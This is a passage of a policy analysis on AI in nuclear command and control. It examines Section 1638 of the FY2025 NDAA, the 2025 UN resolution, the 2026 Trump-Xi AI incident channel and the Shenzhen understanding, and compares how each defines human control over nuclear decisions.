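If Washington wrote its own criteria and officials followed them, American practice would be safer, but Beijing and Moscow would have no proof that the criteria were being followed. Saltini and Pan's numerical limit would be no easier to verify than a pledge of human control. To check the calculation, a rival would need to know how the warning network is built and where it fails, which is the same information an attacker would want.

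Outside researchers already face this problem. SIPRI (2026) compared how China, India and the United States use AI in their nuclear and related systems, but official documents were too unclear to show where each country applied human control. The study had to rely heavily on technical, media and industry reports to identify where each country might be applying it.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes independent audits and regular reports from military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. It also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks," automated blocks that would prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. These ideas are more specific than a pledge and fit the argument of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) that security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational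 safeguards.

A rival would still learn less from software audits than from the inspections under New START. An inspector could count the warheads on a missile, and changing that number took time and work that the other side might notice. A military could replace a model, or switch off the step that requires a person's approval, soon after the auditors left. Governments could disclose some safeguards without exposing their networks, such as a rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack before a warning reaches the president, but their rivals could not verify what they disclosed.

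## How far Washington, Beijing and Moscow have taken up the proposed steps

Congress passed a provision on AI and nuclear weapons some weeks before the CNAS report came out. It is Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets policy for the US military. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D ("Artificial Intelligence")*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives the date of enactment as December 23, 2024, five weeks after the Lima statement. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode says it worked on the provision with the armed services committees of both houses.

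### A soft rule in American law

The FY 2025 NDAA makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The act lists three ways AI might do so: by interfering with how the weapons work, with the validation of messages from command authorities, or with the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

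The second item covers a danger that the Lima statement leaves out. Crews have to be able to tell a real launch order from a forged one, and software that can imitate a voice or break into a network makes forgery easier. The third item goes further than Lima by requiring people to act when the order is carried out. Vaddi's case of weapons that strike autonomously after the president's order would be compatible with Lima but is hard to reconcile with this requirement, although one crew member releasing the weapons at the start might satisfy it.

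Neither the Biden-Xi statement nor the FY2025 NDAA provision covers the stage before the decision, when software assesses the warning and ranks the options. Encode presents this as a strength, since the provision lets the military use AI in early warning and strategic communications. But Shanahan worries about this stage, as do Saltini and Pan. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described the provision as a policy that Biden and Xi had both agreed to in Lima. That is imprecise, because Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision, while Congress wrote about protecting the steps that follow it.

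The provision is also weak as law. Its title, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with "Sense of Congress," a label Congress normally uses for nonbinding opinions, and its main verb is "should." Biden's October 2024 framework was a flat prohibition, but the executive branch could rewrite it without asking Congress. Both were in place when Donald Trump's second term began, though the provision was harder to change.

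The provision also does not specify who must act, at which step, or with what evidence, which are the criteria CNAS asked for. The Pentagon may have written some since. Work on these criteria, like work on the report's proposals to study the links between AI and nuclear weapons and to include AI in reviews of the arsenal, could make considerable progress without much of it becoming public.

### No nuclear-armed state voted yes

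On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to the United Nations press account, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over these systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

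*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents of the text. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

Britain and France voted against the resolution three years after promising human control themselves, possibly because of its scope. The resolution covers whole systems, while the Lima statement covers only the launch decision. A strict reading of "control" could apply to software that already sorts satellite signals or reroutes messages, so a government could sincerely intend to leave the launch order to its president and still refuse to promise that much. Some of the nine probably also dislike having other UN members set rules for their command systems.

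The American vote against a second resolution is harder to explain by the resolution's scope. It dealt with military AI in general, and one of its main effects was to arrange informal exchanges between governments in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. Washington was evidently unwilling even to discuss the subject in this forum. On both resolutions, China was less opposed than the United States, which had spent two years asking it to accept human control.

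Klare calls the NC3 resolution the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risk that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decisions. The resolution also put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session, according to the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). RSIS values it mainly as a platform for further discussion. Such a platform is useful, but the norm CNAS had in mind requires the participation of the nuclear-armed states, which have so far not joined.

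### Trump and Xi set up a channel for AI incidents

New START expired in February 2026, and the NPT review conference that spring failed. By then, contacts between the American and Chinese leaders were more promising. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

In May, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to build what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability." The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) describes this as a relationship in which cooperation comes first, competition has limits and the two sides manage their differences. Arms controllers use "strategic stability" much more narrowly, so agreeing to the Chinese phrase does not amount to an agreement about nuclear forces.

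Washington and Beijing made more definite commitments at the September summit. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements, printed together in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical in wording, except that the White House writes "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

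The channel and the memorandum come closer than anything else the two governments did in this period to CNAS's recommendation on risk reduction and crisis management with China. Neither government credited the report in these statements, and both had their own reasons for wanting a way to discuss AI accidents.

ChinaTechNews compared the new channel to a nuclear hotline. The two are more alike in form than in purpose, because neither government's one-sentence description of the channel mentions nuclear weapons or defines an "incident." An AI agent that breaks into a hospital network would presumably count as one. A warning model that mistakes a missile test for an attack might also count, but a call about it would have to reach different people within minutes, and they would need the authority to say what their own forces were doing. The military memorandum seems better suited to such calls,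 but in September the two sides had only agreed to sign it.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 alongside the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where Biden and Xi had made the Lima statement two years earlier. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, and counted it among the trip's main achievements.

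Bessent described the agreement in three ways, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," and later that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved." The first version would cover even a drone's choice of which way to turn. The other two cover only major actions or operations, and he did not define "major."

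He did not mention nuclear weapons, but the understanding would cover a nuclear strike by implication, since a strike is clearly a major military operation. However, being "involved" is a weaker requirement than having "control", because a person who switches on a system and lets it run is involved in what it does next without controlling it.

Beijing did not confirm his account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control." Xi had made a similar general appeal in Washington in September, and Xinhua presents this one as his own view, not as an agreement with Trump. Yang and Wang's fuller Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump proposed cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence."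 Neither version mentions military decisions or nuclear use. Trump himself said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Vaddi judged success with China by whether both sides published the same sentence, which they did for Lima but not for Shenzhen. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, and nothing in the Chinese texts contradicts him. But if a Chinese official later denied that Xi had agreed to anything about military AI, Washington would have no Chinese document to cite. Udinmwen (2026) added in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

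By late 2026 there were at least six official descriptions of the human role, and they differ in what they require a person to do and where.

| Formula | What it asks of people | Where it applies | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT working paper, 2022 | Control and involvement | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | The United States, Britain and France |
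| Lima statement, 2024 | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China, each in its own summary |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Positive actions | Carrying out the president's decision | The US Congress |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Control and oversight | Whole NC3 systems | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed |
| Russia's NPT report, 2026 | Decisive involvement and judgment | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Russia |
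| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Involvement | Major military actions, or any military decision | Bessent, describing what Trump and Xi agreed |

Bessent's version would improve on the Lima statement in one respect, because the Lima statement does not address entanglement. Suppose one side lets an AI system decide when to disable enemy satellites, and one of those satellites also carries nuclear orders. The Lima statement would allow this because nobody has decided to use a nuclear weapon. A rule that a person must take part in every major military action might forbid it, depending on whether jamming a satellite counts as major. That might become clear only after the other side had reacted.

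Bessent also insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with the race for AI supremacy. That same week, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The understanding may stay separate from the AI race, but the nuclear talks of the Biden years are a discouraging precedent. American and Chinese officials met on arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China had tied arms control to Taiwan much as Lokker described Russia tying it to Ukraine. In Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan again in the same meeting as AI.

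### Russia joins a declaration that leaves out AI

Later on November 19, Vladimir Putin joined the other two presidents for the first summit of its kind. The declaration they released, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In that point, the three presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other points deal with UN reform, refined petroleum supplies, and the immunity of state officials from bodies such as the International Criminal Court.

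The promise of dialogue is still a change, because Washington had broken off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and its contacts with Beijing in 2026 had been limited to quiet meetings about American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. But the presidents set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin told reporters that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on nuclear war positive but said that "we need much more than rhetoric."

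China's position may have moved a little. Beijing has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their arsenals. Arms Control Today noted that the published text of Xi's speech left this condition out. Trump, however, told Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. If he reported that correctly, China still sets the condition in private.

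Lokker had expected a long period without arms control but with room for modest risk reduction, and the declaration closely fits that forecast. It also fits his view that Moscow treats arms control as part of a struggle against a Western-dominated order. China hosted the summit, no European government took part, and the sentence on nuclear weapons appeared on the same page as a complaint about an international court that has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. A simpler explanation is that Russia signed the declaration because it gave up nothing by doing so.

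Lokker's warning about a bad deal is harder to judge. He feared that Trump would accept Russian demands on European security to get an agreement, but the declaration contains no such concession and doesn't mention the war in Ukraine. Putin did gain in other ways. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters that Putin had won credibility and an "escape from pariah status," while Trump got a photo opportunity. On that view, the United States gave Putin recognition in return for a promise of talks with no date set. That is a poor deal, but a much smaller concession than Lokker feared, and a later president could reverse it more easily than one on troops or missiles in Europe.

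The missing sentence about AI is a little surprising, because a joint version would have committed none of the three countries to anything new in principle. The United States and China had affirmed human control in Lima, and Russia had made its own declaration in the spring. But they would have had to agree on the wording, and Russia has resisted others' definitions more stubbornly than the idea itself. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Trump or Xi asked for such a sentence. Bessent's remarks and the declaration neither repeat nor withdraw the Lima sentence.

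### Two ways back to the nuclear question

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are likely to take up much of the meeting, since the leaders still have to settle import duty cuts and the future of their trade truce. The two sides could also include one agreed sentence on military AI that mentions nuclear weapons in both readouts, without further negotiation over arsenals.

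In 2026 the United States and China created a dialogue and an incident channel for AI but held no formal nuclear arms control talks. This bears out Perry World House's point that concern about AI has a momentum that arms control lacks. So far the two governments have not carried that momentum over to nuclear weapons.

CNAS recommended raising AI in nuclear talks and nuclear risk in AI talks. After Shenzhen, American officials could do both with China but only the first with Russia. The AI dialogue with China already exists, and they could use it to ask what counts as an incident when a warning system is involved. They could also raise AI with Beijing in the three-way nuclear dialogue, once it has a date. Russia has no part in the AI dialogue. The three-way talks are the only new forum it has accepted, and American officials would have to raise AI there as a nuclear risk.
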